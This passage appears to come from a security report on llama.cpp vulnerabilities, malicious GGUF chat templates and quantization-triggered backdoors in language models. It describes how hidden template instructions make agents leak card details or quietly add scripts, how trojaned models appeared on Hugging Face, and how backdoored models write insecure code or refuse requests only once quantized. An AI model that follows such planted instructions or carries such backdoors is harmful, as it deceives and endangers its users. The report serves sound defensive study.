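Most of the flaws that Tokarev and Itach presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026 are also of this kind. The two Cyera researchers audited llama.cpp where Android apps call it, where llama-server handles web requests, and where the engine reads GGUF metadata. The security company VulnCheck assigned ten CVE numbers to their findings. The table covers seven of these and a race between threads on Android, whose CVE number is not among the ten. It is unclear whether the Android race replaced one of the ten or is an eleventh flaw.

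| Class | CVE | What the code fails to do | What an attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use-after-free | CVE-2026-43631 | Keep the model in memory until a request has finished with it | Access to a server that unloads idle models |
| Use-after-free | CVE-2026-43632 | The same, in six functions that bypass the server's task queue | The same |
| Use-after-free | CVE-2026-70640 | Stop an Android app from freeing memory that another thread is using | Influence over the app's input and timing |
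| Faulty release of memory | CVE-2026-43622 | Release memory with the routine that matches the one that reserved it | An app with the old Android code |
| Integer overflow | CVE-2026-43627 | Check a multiplication that sets the size of a batch | A program that passes on the attacker's numbers |
| Integer overflow and heap overflow | CVE-2026-43629 | Check the size of a saved conversation before restoring it | Write access to the server's folder of saved states |
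| Integer underflow and out-of-bounds read | CVE-2026-43628 | Check a subtraction in a setting that discourages repetition | The ability to send a web request |
| Out-of-bounds read | CVE-2026-43630 | Check a sequence number in a saved state | Write access to the folder of saved states |

An integer underflow is an overflow in the other direction. In a single byte that can't hold negative numbers, 3 − 5 gives 254. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026) describes one that an attacker can trigger with a web request, without logging in, which makes it easier to reach than most of the other flaws.

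Exploiting the batch flaw depends much more on the program around llama.cpp. A program calls `llama_batch_init` to reserve memory for the tokens it wants to process together, and the function multiplies numbers the program supplies without checking the result. According to VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1283–b9058 Integer Overflow in llama_batch_init() Function* (2026), the product can wrap around, and later operations can then write past the end of the reserved memory. Most programs choose these numbers themselves, so an attacker can exploit the flaw only if a program accepts them from outside.

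Severity scores don't always reflect such conditions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the saved-state overflow 9.2 out of 10, although the attacker must already be able to write to a folder on the server. The flaw is serious on a server where customers can supply saved states but minor on a laptop.

### When an idle server unloads its model

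Both server use-after-free flaws involve the `--sleep-idle-seconds` option, which the developers added in December 2025. If no request arrives for the chosen number of seconds, llama-server frees the model's memory, then reloads the model when someone needs it again. The option is useful when several models take turns on one GPU. Remote attackers can trigger the flaws only if the operator has set it to a positive number.

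Turning a request's text into tokens requires the model's vocabulary, which is stored in the model object. The problem occurs when a request arrives just as the idle period ends.

| Step | Thread handling the request | Main thread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Confirms that the server is awake | Counts the idle time |
| 2 | Reads and interprets the request | Decides that the server is idle |
| 3 | Still reading | Frees the model, including its vocabulary |
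| 4 | Looks up the text in the vocabulary at its old address | |

The server uses a lock to make one thread wait for another, but the thread handling the request releases it right after step 1. The main thread also clears some of its references to the model but not the one to the vocabulary. Tokarev and Itach's remedy is to clear that reference and hold the lock while a request uses the vocabulary. An engine that runs each model in its own process could instead free the memory by ending the process, which would leave no old address behind.

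VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) covers the six functions in the table's second row, some of which only convert text to tokens or count tokens. Tokarev and Itach consider the required timing easier to achieve because these functions skip the queue that organises the server's main work.

There is strong evidence for the bug, because AddressSanitizer showed the main thread freeing memory that a request thread then used. The evidence for a takeover is weaker, because the researchers stopped once they controlled an address that the program read from. They would still have needed to bypass address randomisation and build a fake vocabulary that didn't crash the program during its next few reads.

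The official record, VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), nevertheless describes the flaw as allowing attackers to run arbitrary code. It rates the severity at 9.2 under the newest scoring system and 8.1 under the previous one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* emphasizes the narrow timing window more. An attacker can try again after a failure, but failures may crash the server. Tokarev and Itach suggest treating repeated crashes after idle periods as a possible warning sign.

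### The same mistake on a phone

An Android app typically generates text on a background thread to keep the screen responsive. When the user leaves a chat, the thread that handles the screen may free the model's working memory. In llama.cpp's old Android sample code, all threads shared the same few addresses, and the lock did not prevent one thread from freeing the memory while another was still generating text.

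The researchers got further here than on the server and ran code. This could expose the app's private files and saved passwords, but would not automatically expose the rest of the phone. One of their two suggested ways past address randomisation also assumes that the attacker already has code running inside the app, and such code would already have the app's permissions. The attack looks more practical if the attacker can work entirely through text that the app processes, which the researchers argue is possible.

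llama.cpp's developers removed the old code in build b7446, on 17 December 2025. The same change removed the code behind the mismatched release of memory, which VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1886–b7445 Double Free via llama-android.cpp* (2026) describes. Tokarev and Itach call the fix for the race partial, because the new C++ code still shares addresses without a lock and relies on the app's Kotlin code to make calls one at a time. Other native code in the same app could bypass that. Dozens of projects had also copied the old sample, and updating llama.cpp does not replace their copies.

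### Spreading a model over several machines

If a model doesn't fit on one computer, llama.cpp can divide the work among several. Each helper machine runs a remote procedure call (RPC) server, which lets another program run functions on it. The main machine sends weights and a list of operations, and the helper does the arithmetic. The server normally listens on port 50052 and requires no login.

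The RPC server receives actual memory addresses from the other machine, not offsets like those in a GGUF file. Each tensor description identifies a buffer, the block of memory that is supposed to hold the tensor, and the server has to check that the whole tensor lies inside it. For a 400-byte buffer at address 10,000, a 100-byte tensor must start between 10,000 and 10,300.

In CVE-2026-34159, the server skipped this check when the client gave the buffer as 0, meaning none, but still used the address, so anyone who could connect could read and write the program's memory. According to the GitHub advisory, address randomisation did not help because the server identifies its buffers by their real addresses and gives those addresses to the client. The person who reported the flaw used it to run a command with administrator rights inside a test container, whereas the idle-server flaws lack a full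 demonstration.

The developers had already fixed two flaws with the same cause in 2024 by adding checks to the commands for reading and writing a tensor. The command for running a calculation used a different code path and remained vulnerable, as it had been since the first version of the RPC server in May 2024. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* lists b8492 as the first build with the fix.

That fix did not cover the other values in a tensor description either. Debian's *CVE-2026-78147*, published in August 2026, describes how the server accepted an operation and its settings without checking them. Three more RPC flaws followed in August and September:

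- CraftedSignal's *Use-After-Free Vulnerability in llama.cpp RPC Server* (2026) describes CVE-2026-39909, in the command that repeats an earlier calculation. It could allow an attacker to run code and has a score of 8.1.
- Intruder's *CVE-2026-78148* (2026) covers a crash when the server uses an empty address. A proposed fix was waiting for approval when the record appeared.
- Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* covers a tensor shape that makes the server stop itself.

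Another missing bounds check, CVE-2026-137567, followed in November. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped the check when the destination of a copy was a tensor with no elements. The server still copied data to the address in the request, which could be outside the buffer. A programmer could easily miss this because an empty tensor needs no space. Both this flaw and CVE-2026-34159 came from treating a zero as a reason to skip the check.

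According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), the flaw affects builds from b11450 up to, but not including, b12658. The developers released b12658 on 24 November, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. In November, Ollama adopted b12257, an affected build, but the flaw matters only where someone runs the RPC server.

Fewer people run the RPC server than use llama.cpp. Whoever compiles the program has to turn RPC support on, and by default the server accepts connections only from the same computer. Its main purpose is to spread work across several machines, which requires changing that default, so the people who use it as intended are the ones at risk. Build b12658 fixes both missing bounds checks. It may not fix everything else, because the project's tracker automatically closed the reports behind CVE-2026-78147 and CVE-2026-86317 after inactivity. Keeping strangers off the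 RPC server's network is therefore more important than running any particular build.

### Why the project closed Cyera's reports

Tokarev and Itach reported the batch flaw on 13 July 2025, and the project closed the report on 5 January 2026 without a fix. On 7 January they submitted the Android reports, which the project closed the same day. They reported the idle-server flaw around April 2026, and the project closed that report around May, also without a fix. The researchers had been asking MITRE for CVE numbers since October 2025, but MITRE never assigned any, so they turned to VulnCheck. On 1 June they tested build b9445 and found five of the ten flaws unpatched. They published their own patches, and the CVE records followed on 6 August.

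The maintainers don't seem to have explained these decisions in public. The Android closures are the easiest to understand, because the project had deleted the code three weeks before the reports arrived. Deleting it didn't fix apps that still had old copies, but the maintainers had no way to update those.

The project's general rules offer some clues about the other reports. According to llama.cpp's security policy, the maintainers are volunteers who work on a reasonable-effort basis, and they ask other contributors to help review private reports. The policy does not count server crashes, or problems caused by ignoring its safety advice, as vulnerabilities. In April 2025, *security : add note about RPC and server functionality* (Gerganov, 2025) added to that advice a warning not to use the RPC server or llama-server on an untrusted network. The project had treated RPC reports this way before.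 A 2025 crash report on llama.cpp's public tracker was, by its own account, first filed as a private security report and made public after a discussion with the maintainers, because the RPC server was still experimental.

The rules for llama-server are less consistent. In January 2026, ngxson wrote that the server's security programme "should only target use case of public network deployment". ngxson wanted to exclude features meant for private use, such as running the web interface like a desktop program. By that standard, the idle-server flaw should count, since strangers can trigger it over a network. But the policy also warns against running llama-server on a public network, and a maintainer could cite that warning to dismiss a report of the flaw.

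Workload may be part of the explanation. Stanley (2026), who handles security reports for other large open-source projects, described their processes in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* as "bursting at the seams under the current flood of reports". llama.cpp could well have the same problem, although Stanley was not writing about that project.

Cyera's complaint about the idle-server report seems fair, even though the company has a commercial interest in publicity and the records make its server finding sound closer to a takeover than it was. The flaw is in a feature that the project documents, a standard testing tool confirmed it, and the repair looks small. The batch flaw is more debatable, because many C libraries expect the calling program to supply sensible numbers, but a check there would add almost no overhead. The project has also fixed at least one flaw outside its scope rules.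 It fixed CVE-2026-34159 in the RPC server, whereas CERT/CC, to which the finder had first reported the flaw, closed the case.

### Which of the ten have a fix

VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b5702–b7653 Out-of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure* (2026) links to an official patch for the address leak, CVE-2026-43630. Four of the five flaws that were unpatched in June were the two idle-server flaws, the batch overflow and the saved-state overflow. The fifth was probably the underflow in the repetition setting, because VulnCheck lists b9058 as the last affected build for it and for both overflows.

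Builds later than the listed range may still be vulnerable. The record for CVE-2026-43631 ends its range at b9060, but the researchers still found the flaw in b9445, and the record treats builds outside the range as affected by default. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026), which includes changes up to late October, lists no official fix. Its automatically generated advice is to install a fixed release, but it points to Cyera's patches for the fix itself. Debian's *CVE-2026-43631* lists the status of its llama.cpp package, version 0.4.1, as undetermined.

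The developers may since have fixed the idle-server flaws without announcing it, as Ollama did with Bleeding Llama, but none of these records lists a safe build. Until one does, operators can avoid both flaws by leaving `--sleep-idle-seconds` off, though an idle model will then stay in memory.

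## What harm can a valid GGUF file do without a memory error?

A GGUF file that passes every size check and loads without a memory error can still harm the person who runs it, mainly through its chat template, the small program that builds the model's prompt. An attacker can rewrite the template to give the model instructions that the user never sees. In one Python package, since fixed, a rewritten template could also run commands on the user's computer. In November 2026 a researcher reported five GGUF models on Hugging Face with malicious templates. Two of the files also contained a Windows trojan, stored after the weights.

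### From a conversation to a prompt

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's replies. The model reads a single continuous text, so a chat template joins the messages together, using markers that the model learned in training. Most templates use Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops that web developers also use to fill in pages.

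A simple, harmless template might have three rules:

1. If the conversation has no system message, write a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant."
2. For each message, write a marker that opens a turn, the role, the text and a marker that closes the turn.
3. At the end, write the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the operator has set no instructions. The prompt begins with the default system message, continues with the question and stops where the answer should start. The model continues the text with "Canberra". The chat window shows only the question and the answer, so even this template adds text that nobody typed and the user doesn't see.

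Real templates can run to hundreds of lines, because they also describe tools and turn reasoning on or off. Each model family has its own markers, and a model gives worse answers with the wrong ones, so engines normally use the template that comes with the model. The template runs on every prompt, not just once when the model loads (Elliott, 2026, *The Program You Never Read*).

### A template that reached Python

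llama-cpp-python is a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp. In May 2024 its developer fixed CVE-2024-34359, which let a GGUF file's template run commands on the user's computer.

A Jinja2 template can look up properties of the Python objects it handles. Without restrictions, those lookups can lead from an ordinary value to functions that run operating-system commands. Jinja2 has a sandbox that blocks the dangerous lookups, but llama-cpp-python didn't use it. GitHub's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 and lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. Version 0.2.72 fixes it.

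The package used the file's template only if the calling program had not chosen a chat format and the package did not recognise the template as standard. These conditions gave little protection, since a rewritten template is unlikely to match a standard one. The commands ran when someone sent the model a message, not while the file was loading.

A program that renders a GGUF model's Jinja template without a sandbox will execute any code in it. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* extends this warning to any program that loads such a model, which is too broad. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that engines written in C++ use a restricted interpreter with no access to Python, so the attack fails there.

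### Templates that only add words

A sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding hidden instructions, because templates are meant to write text. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this attack on GGUF models in July 2025 and warned that a repository could display a clean template online while the downloaded file contained a different one.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well a backdoor in the chat template works. They added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing GGUF models and left the weights alone. If the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the new lines put an extra system message ahead of the operator's own. Otherwise, the template produces the same prompt as before. The triggers are ordinary phrases that a victim may type sooner or later, so the attacker needs no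 contact with the victim after publishing the file.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the original template and the altered one, both with and without the trigger.

| Hidden instruction | Trigger phrase | Original template, no trigger | Altered template and trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give plausible but wrong answers | "please answer precisely" | 90% of answers correct | 15% correct |
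| Include a certain web address | "include references if relevant" | Never included | Included in 90% of answers |
| Hide the address in a comment | The same | Never included | 81% |
| Include the address in encoded form | The same | Never included | 67% |

Neither the trigger alone nor the altered template alone changed accuracy much, and neither ever produced the web address. The wrong answers were close enough to the truth to be believable. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave Sydney as the capital of Australia and misdated Nikola Tesla's move to the United States by three years.

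Larger models often followed the hidden instruction more reliably. Llama 3.2 1B still got 19% of the questions right, while Llama 3.1 70B got 0.2%. Fogel and colleagues argue that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to exploit this way, though they say they haven't shown that one causes the other. The two Qwen3 models don't fit the pattern well. They kept far more correct answers than older Qwen2.5 models of similar size, and Qwen3-4B still got 68% right.

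The choice of engine made little difference. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell to between 2% and 8% on all four. Each engine renders the template before the model runs, so the model receives the same altered prompt. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate paper, similarly uses a template to put a hidden instruction into the system prompt, but its aim is to manipulate classification tasks.

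### When the model can act

An agent is a program that lets a model use tools, such as a browser or a command line, so a hidden instruction can lead to actions as well as wrong answers. In one demonstration by Fogel and colleagues, a browser agent was shopping in a mock store. When the payment form appeared, the altered template inserted an instruction to send the card details to the researchers' server. The agent did so in all four trials and then completed the purchase as usual. In another demonstration, the phrase "make it production ready" caused a coding agent to add a script from an outside address to the web page it was building. The agent did not mention the script when it explained its changes.

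The researchers also ran larger tests with three models on two standard benchmarks for attacks on agents.

| Model | AgentDojo: attack succeeded | Agent Security Bench: attack succeeded | Agent Security Bench: rate without the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-8B | 61% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69% | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 16% | 6% |

On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger was below 1% for all three models. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's low score to its long reasoning and say it is not a safety property. But in nearly half of the failed attacks, the model reasoned only about the user's task, not the hidden instruction. That protected the user, whatever the cause, although an attacker could probably succeed more often with a more detailed instruction.

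According to the paper's abstract, the attack bypassed every defence the researchers tested. Most of those defences mark or filter text that arrives from web pages and tools, so they had little effect on text the template placed in the system message. One of them did cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face and showed that the site's scans did not flag one of them, a version of Phi-4 mini. They had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio said users were responsible for deciding which models to trust.

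### Five malicious models in November 2026

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of them were GGUF repositories. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Düzgün found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

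| Account | Model | Downloads | What the file contained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mir2k | Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF | 1,488 | A trojan after the last tensor, and later a malicious template |
| Mir2k | Inkling-2-Mini-Uncensored-GGUF | 458 | The same trojan in compressed form, and later a malicious template |
| timdedid | Three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model | 482 in total | A template aimed at agents |

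Mir2k uploaded its two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If the user copied and ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

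Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan. The user had to run an unexplained command, and a user willing to do that might also have run one that downloaded a trojan from the internet. Because the trojan was stored in the model file, the victim had already downloaded it, and the file was so large that an extra 11 MB didn't stand out.

The delay also meant that anyone who inspected the first template on 24 November would have found nothing wrong with it. But it limited the attack, because people who downloaded the files before 26 November got the trojan without the command that starts it. Mir2k's count of 1,946 downloads includes those people, so fewer than that could have shown a user the command.

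The timdedid templates worked more like the ones Fogel and colleagues tested. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download a script and run it secretly. Because that phrase is so common, the instruction would have appeared in many ordinary conversations. It could do damage only if the model followed it and the agent had permission to run commands. The model had 1.7 billion weights, and the much larger Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's task in fewer than one in five AgentDojo attempts, so many attempts might have failed. Düzgün could not recover the script, and nobody has publicly explained what it did.

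### What the platforms did, and who has checked the findings

Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, and that the download count had reached 2,807 by 28 November. KIberblick's German article *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed through Hugging Face's API that they were disabled on 29 November. Disabling a repository does not remove copies already downloaded.

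A copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, with 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the file's SHA-256 hash matched the one Düzgün had published. None of the accounts of the case reports any action by Ollama.

The findings rest mainly on Düzgün's own analysis. The matching hash proves that Ollama was offering the same file, but KIberblick did not download the model or examine the trojan. Faisal and ThreatRoundup mostly summarise the original report. Hugging Face disabled the repositories, which supports the report, but the company doesn't seem to have published its own analysis. Düzgün released a free scanner with the report, so he has some interest in drawing attention to the problem.

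The evidence doesn't support the claim of more than 2,400 "victims" in the title of his report. He writes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected, if any. The number of malicious models is also uncertain. *Canary*, an unsigned and undated web page, claims 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, but it is a weak source and may define "malicious" more broadly.

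### Why GGUF readers ignore extra bytes

A GGUF reader loads only the parts of the file that the tensor table points to. The header doesn't give the file's length, and readers such as llama.cpp don't require the last tensor to end where the file does, so an extra 11 MB at the end has no effect on how the model loads or answers. Developers have had less reason to check for extra data because it causes no memory error, whereas a file that is too short can cause an out-of-bounds read, as in Bleeding Llama. A reader could reject a file with extra data using one comparison, allowing for a little padding.

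The safetensors loader already makes this comparison. According to its source code on docs.rs, it checks that each tensor starts exactly where the previous one ended. It also rejects the file if the combined length of the 8-byte length field, the header and the tensors differs from the file's actual length. With a 1,000-byte header and 32,768 bytes of tensors, the file must be exactly 33,776 bytes long.

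Early versions had no such check. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reviewed the library for the security company Trail of Bits and found that it accepted data after the last tensor. They worried about files that are valid in two formats at once. ZIP programs look for a file's table of contents at the end, so a ZIP archive appended to a safetensors file can still work. Two programs could then load different models from the same file. A copy of the safetensors documentation on GitLink gives this danger as the reason the tensors must now cover the data without gaps.

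The comparison proves that every byte belongs to a declared tensor, but not that the bytes are useful weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the lowest bits of a model's weights, where changes have little effect on the answers. A safetensors or GGUF file altered this way would still load normally. Another program would have to extract and run the malware, as with Mir2k's trojan.

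### Which of these risks affect GPTQ and AWQ models

GPTQ and AWQ models stored in safetensors files can't carry a trojan after the last tensor, because the loader would reject the file, but they can carry a malicious template. The template is usually in `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`, and the engine runs it on every prompt, as it would for a GGUF model. Fogel and colleagues altered only GGUF files, but their results should largely apply to these models too, because the hidden instructions act on the model whatever the file format. A separate text file is easier to read than a template embedded in several gigabytes of binary data.

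CVE-2024-34359 affected only GGUF models in llama-cpp-python, but a Python program that rendered a GPTQ or AWQ model's template without a sandbox would have the same flaw.

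## Can a model behave badly only after it is quantized?

Yes. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models that write mostly secure code at full precision and mostly insecure code after someone converts them to GGUF. The bad behaviour comes from the weights, so it can occur even when the chat template is clean and the file is well formed. Tests of the original model can therefore miss bad behaviour in the quantized copy that a user runs.

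### One weight and its rounding interval

Rounding turns many different weights into the same stored number. In the earlier example of a block with a scale of 0.10, the weight 0.33 rounded to 3 steps, which the engine restores as 0.30. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 would have given the same result.

| Weight in the original model | Steps | Restored weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26 | 3 | 0.30 |
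| 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.34 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.36 | 4 | 0.40 |

An attacker can move this weight anywhere inside the interval without changing the quantized model. The block's largest weight has to stay where it is, because it sets the scale. Shifts as small as 0.04 can add up, because a model has billions of weights. Suppose a layer adds up 1,000 weights of 0.30, and the attacker moves each of them to 0.34. The sum rises from 300 to 340 in the unquantized model and stays at 300 in the quantized one. If the model's answer depended on whether that sum was above 320, the two versions would answer differently.

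Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two models can have identical quantized versions and still behave differently at full precision. Attacks of this kind mostly rely on that fact. The attacker trains bad behaviour into a model, then trains it away again while keeping each weight inside the interval that quantizes to the same value. The full-precision model becomes harmless, but its quantized version still behaves badly.

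None of this requires a bug in native code. The quantizer, loader and GPU kernels all work as intended, so updating llama.cpp or vLLM doesn't remove the behaviour, and neither would rewriting the loader in safe Rust. But the attacker gains less than from a heap overflow, because the model only produces text. It causes harm only if someone trusts its answer or an agent acts on it.

### Why GGUF was harder to attack

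The first attack of this kind on language models, from 2024, worked on simple 8-bit and 4-bit formats such as INT8, NF4 and FP4, which Python libraries can apply while loading a model. In these formats, each block's scale depends only on its largest weight, so an attacker who leaves that weight alone can calculate exactly how much every other weight can change without changing its quantized value.

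For GGUF's popular "k-quant" types, such as Q4_K_M, however, exact intervals are impractical to calculate because they depend on neighbouring weights. The quantizer handles 256 weights at a time, in sub-blocks of 16 or 32. For each sub-block it tries several scales, often together with a minimum value, and keeps the combination with the smallest error. It then quantizes the scales as well. Changing one weight can change the best scale, which shifts the intervals of all the neighbouring weights.

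Egashira and colleagues worked around this using the quantization error, the difference between a weight and its restored value. A weight of 0.33 that the engine restores as 0.30 has an error of 0.03. Their attack lets that weight move only between 0.30 and 0.33. Moving it towards 0.30 makes the existing scale fit better, so the quantizer will usually store the same number again.

This range is narrower than the true interval, which runs from 0.25 to 0.35. For INT8 and NF4, where the researchers could calculate both, the error-based ranges were about a third to a quarter as wide on average. They still left enough room to hide the behaviour, but they don't guarantee that every stored value stays the same. When the researchers moved weights at random within the ranges for a single GGUF type, up to 15.1% of the restored values changed, but the bad behaviour mostly remained.

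### An honest converter and three bad behaviours

Egashira and colleagues tested a scenario in which the attacker publishes only the full-precision model. An honest third party converts it to GGUF with unmodified tools, and users download the result. Repeating the conversion wouldn't expose the problem, as with any poisoned model.

A dishonest converter can instead plant the behaviour during quantization, as *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describe. Repeating the conversion with an honest quantizer could expose the tampering, because it would produce a different file.

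Egashira and colleagues tested the attack on two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, and on Llama 3.1 8B. The tests covered nine k-quant types, from 2 to 6 bits, and three behaviours: writing insecure code, mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers, and refusing ordinary requests with a plausible excuse. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the attack targeted Q4_K_M.

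| Measure | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, Q4_K_M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code samples with no security flaw found | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Ordinary requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

The code samples were Python programs, which a scanner checked for four common kinds of flaw. At full precision, the attacked model looks better than the original, which might tempt people to download it. General tests don't reveal the attack after quantization either. In the code experiment, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 65.7 to 64.6.

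An attacker can also make a single model misbehave in all nine GGUF types, so they needn't guess which one a user will pick. The results then vary more between types. Llama mentioned McDonald's in 85.9% of answers in Q5_K_S but only 23.9% in Q3_K_S. The paper's abstract gives differences between full and quantized precision of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for McDonald's and 30.1 for refusals. Those are the largest differences from this all-in-one attack, each from a different GGUF type, so they overstate what a typical user would see.

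A further experiment tested whether four small chat models would comply with harmful requests. At full precision, the attacked models complied with at most 14.7% of the requests. After quantization to Q4_K_M, they complied with between 75.0% and 93.7%.

### GPTQ and AWQ after the 2026 attacks

Egashira and colleagues also tried their method, without adapting it, on GPTQ and on HQQ, another 4-bit method. They used the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

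| Target | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantized | McDonald's, full precision | McDonald's, quantized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGUF | 89.2% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 40.2% |
| HQQ | 88.4% | 13.0% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| GPTQ | 96.0% | 42.6% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

On GPTQ, the code attack partly worked and the McDonald's attack almost completely failed. GPTQ adjusts later weights to offset earlier rounding errors, which probably makes its stored numbers harder to predict. Insecure code also seems to survive more disturbance than the other behaviours. In the GGUF experiments, looser ranges disturbed up to 26.7% of the weights, and the McDonald's and refusal attacks failed while the insecure code attack still worked.

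*Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, May 2026) presented an attack that works on GPTQ, which had looked fairly resistant in these results. The attack also works on AWQ and on GGUF's I-quants, a group of types that earlier attacks had failed to compromise. It uses very large weights to coarsen the rounding steps for whole blocks, instead of relying on predictions of small rounding intervals. In the eight-weight example from the start, changing the largest weight from −0.80 to −8.00 would raise the scale from 0.10 to 1.00, and six of the other seven weights would round to zero. An attacker who controls where this happens can predict which weights will become zero after quantization.

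The base model doesn't have to be malicious. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the behaviour in a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that customises a model for one task. They trained adapters for content moderation, financial sentiment and choosing software functions. With the base model at full precision, the adapters made the attacker's chosen decision on at most 7.33% of the targeted inputs, and an ordinary moderation adapter made the same mistake just as often. When the researchers quantized the base model to 4 bits, the rate rose to between 47.67% and 100%, depending on the task and the quantization method. They tested five methods, including GPTQ and AWQ.

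With one simple rounding method, the function-choosing adapter also produced the attacker's choice on 14% of inputs it was not meant to affect, which an operator might notice. Still, someone who downloads a trusted GPTQ or AWQ model and adds a stranger's adapter now has a reason to test the combination.

### Agents, translations and real cases

In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) attacked models that agents use to call software tools, targeting the INT8, NF4 and FP4 formats. The attacked models made the malicious call only when they were quantized and the input contained a trigger. They never made it at full precision on the test inputs, but in the most vulnerable format for each model and task, they made it in 76% to 100% of cases. Earlier methods had mostly failed at this because the quantized models could no longer write valid tool calls, so Liu and Yan changed only certain layers.

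Dardini and colleagues made models swap "friend" and "enemy" when translating military messages from English to Ukrainian. One model swapped none of these terms at full precision and 85.02% of them after quantization to NF4. The researchers generated the messages from templates, which may have made the swaps easier to learn. The attack also reduced the full-precision models' translation quality by 5 to 6 points on a standard 100-point scale, so a strict buyer might have rejected them.

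Researchers built all the attacked models described here, and Dardini and colleagues say that their experiments don't measure how common such attacks are. A real case could be hard to recognise because people expect a compressed model to make more mistakes. A user who got insecure code from one would probably blame the compression.

### Adding noise before quantizing

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every weight before quantizing. This noise can push a weight of 0.34 up to 0.36, so that it rounds to 4 steps instead of 3. Enough of these changes disrupt the behaviour the attacker preserved, while the harmless full-precision model hardly changes.

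The right amount of noise is hard to choose. For Qwen2.5-3B, Egashira and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 restored secure code without much loss of quality. For Llama 3.1 8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 made the model noticeably worse. They found the right level by measuring the attack, which a user who doesn't know the hidden behaviour can't do. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) also found noise unreliable in tests on image classifiers, especially at 4 bits, where accuracy dropped.

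*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared several defences on language models. Noise of 0.001 worked well against attacks that rely on rounding intervals, with an average attack success rate of about 11% in the worst case. With noise of 0.0001, the rate was up to 47.56%. One of these attacks came from *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), which strengthened the method for the simple formats. Zhan and colleagues' attack was much harder to stop.

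| Defence against the large-weight attack | Attack success | MMLU score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.17% | 63.40 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 58.67% | 62.02 |
| QVec, which counteracts the shift in the weights | 65.58% | 62.25 |
| QuantGuard, which changes how weights round | 69.42% | 63.29 |
| ReQOR, small version | 6.92% | 63.58 |
| ReQOR, full version | 0.33% | 63.95 |

These figures are averages over only the eight test configurations in which the attack worked. Noise fails here because it is too small to change how the weights round. For example, a weight of 0.26 in a block whose steps are 1.00 apart rounds to zero with or without a shift of 0.001. QuantGuard can round a weight to a different step, but the steps are still too coarse.

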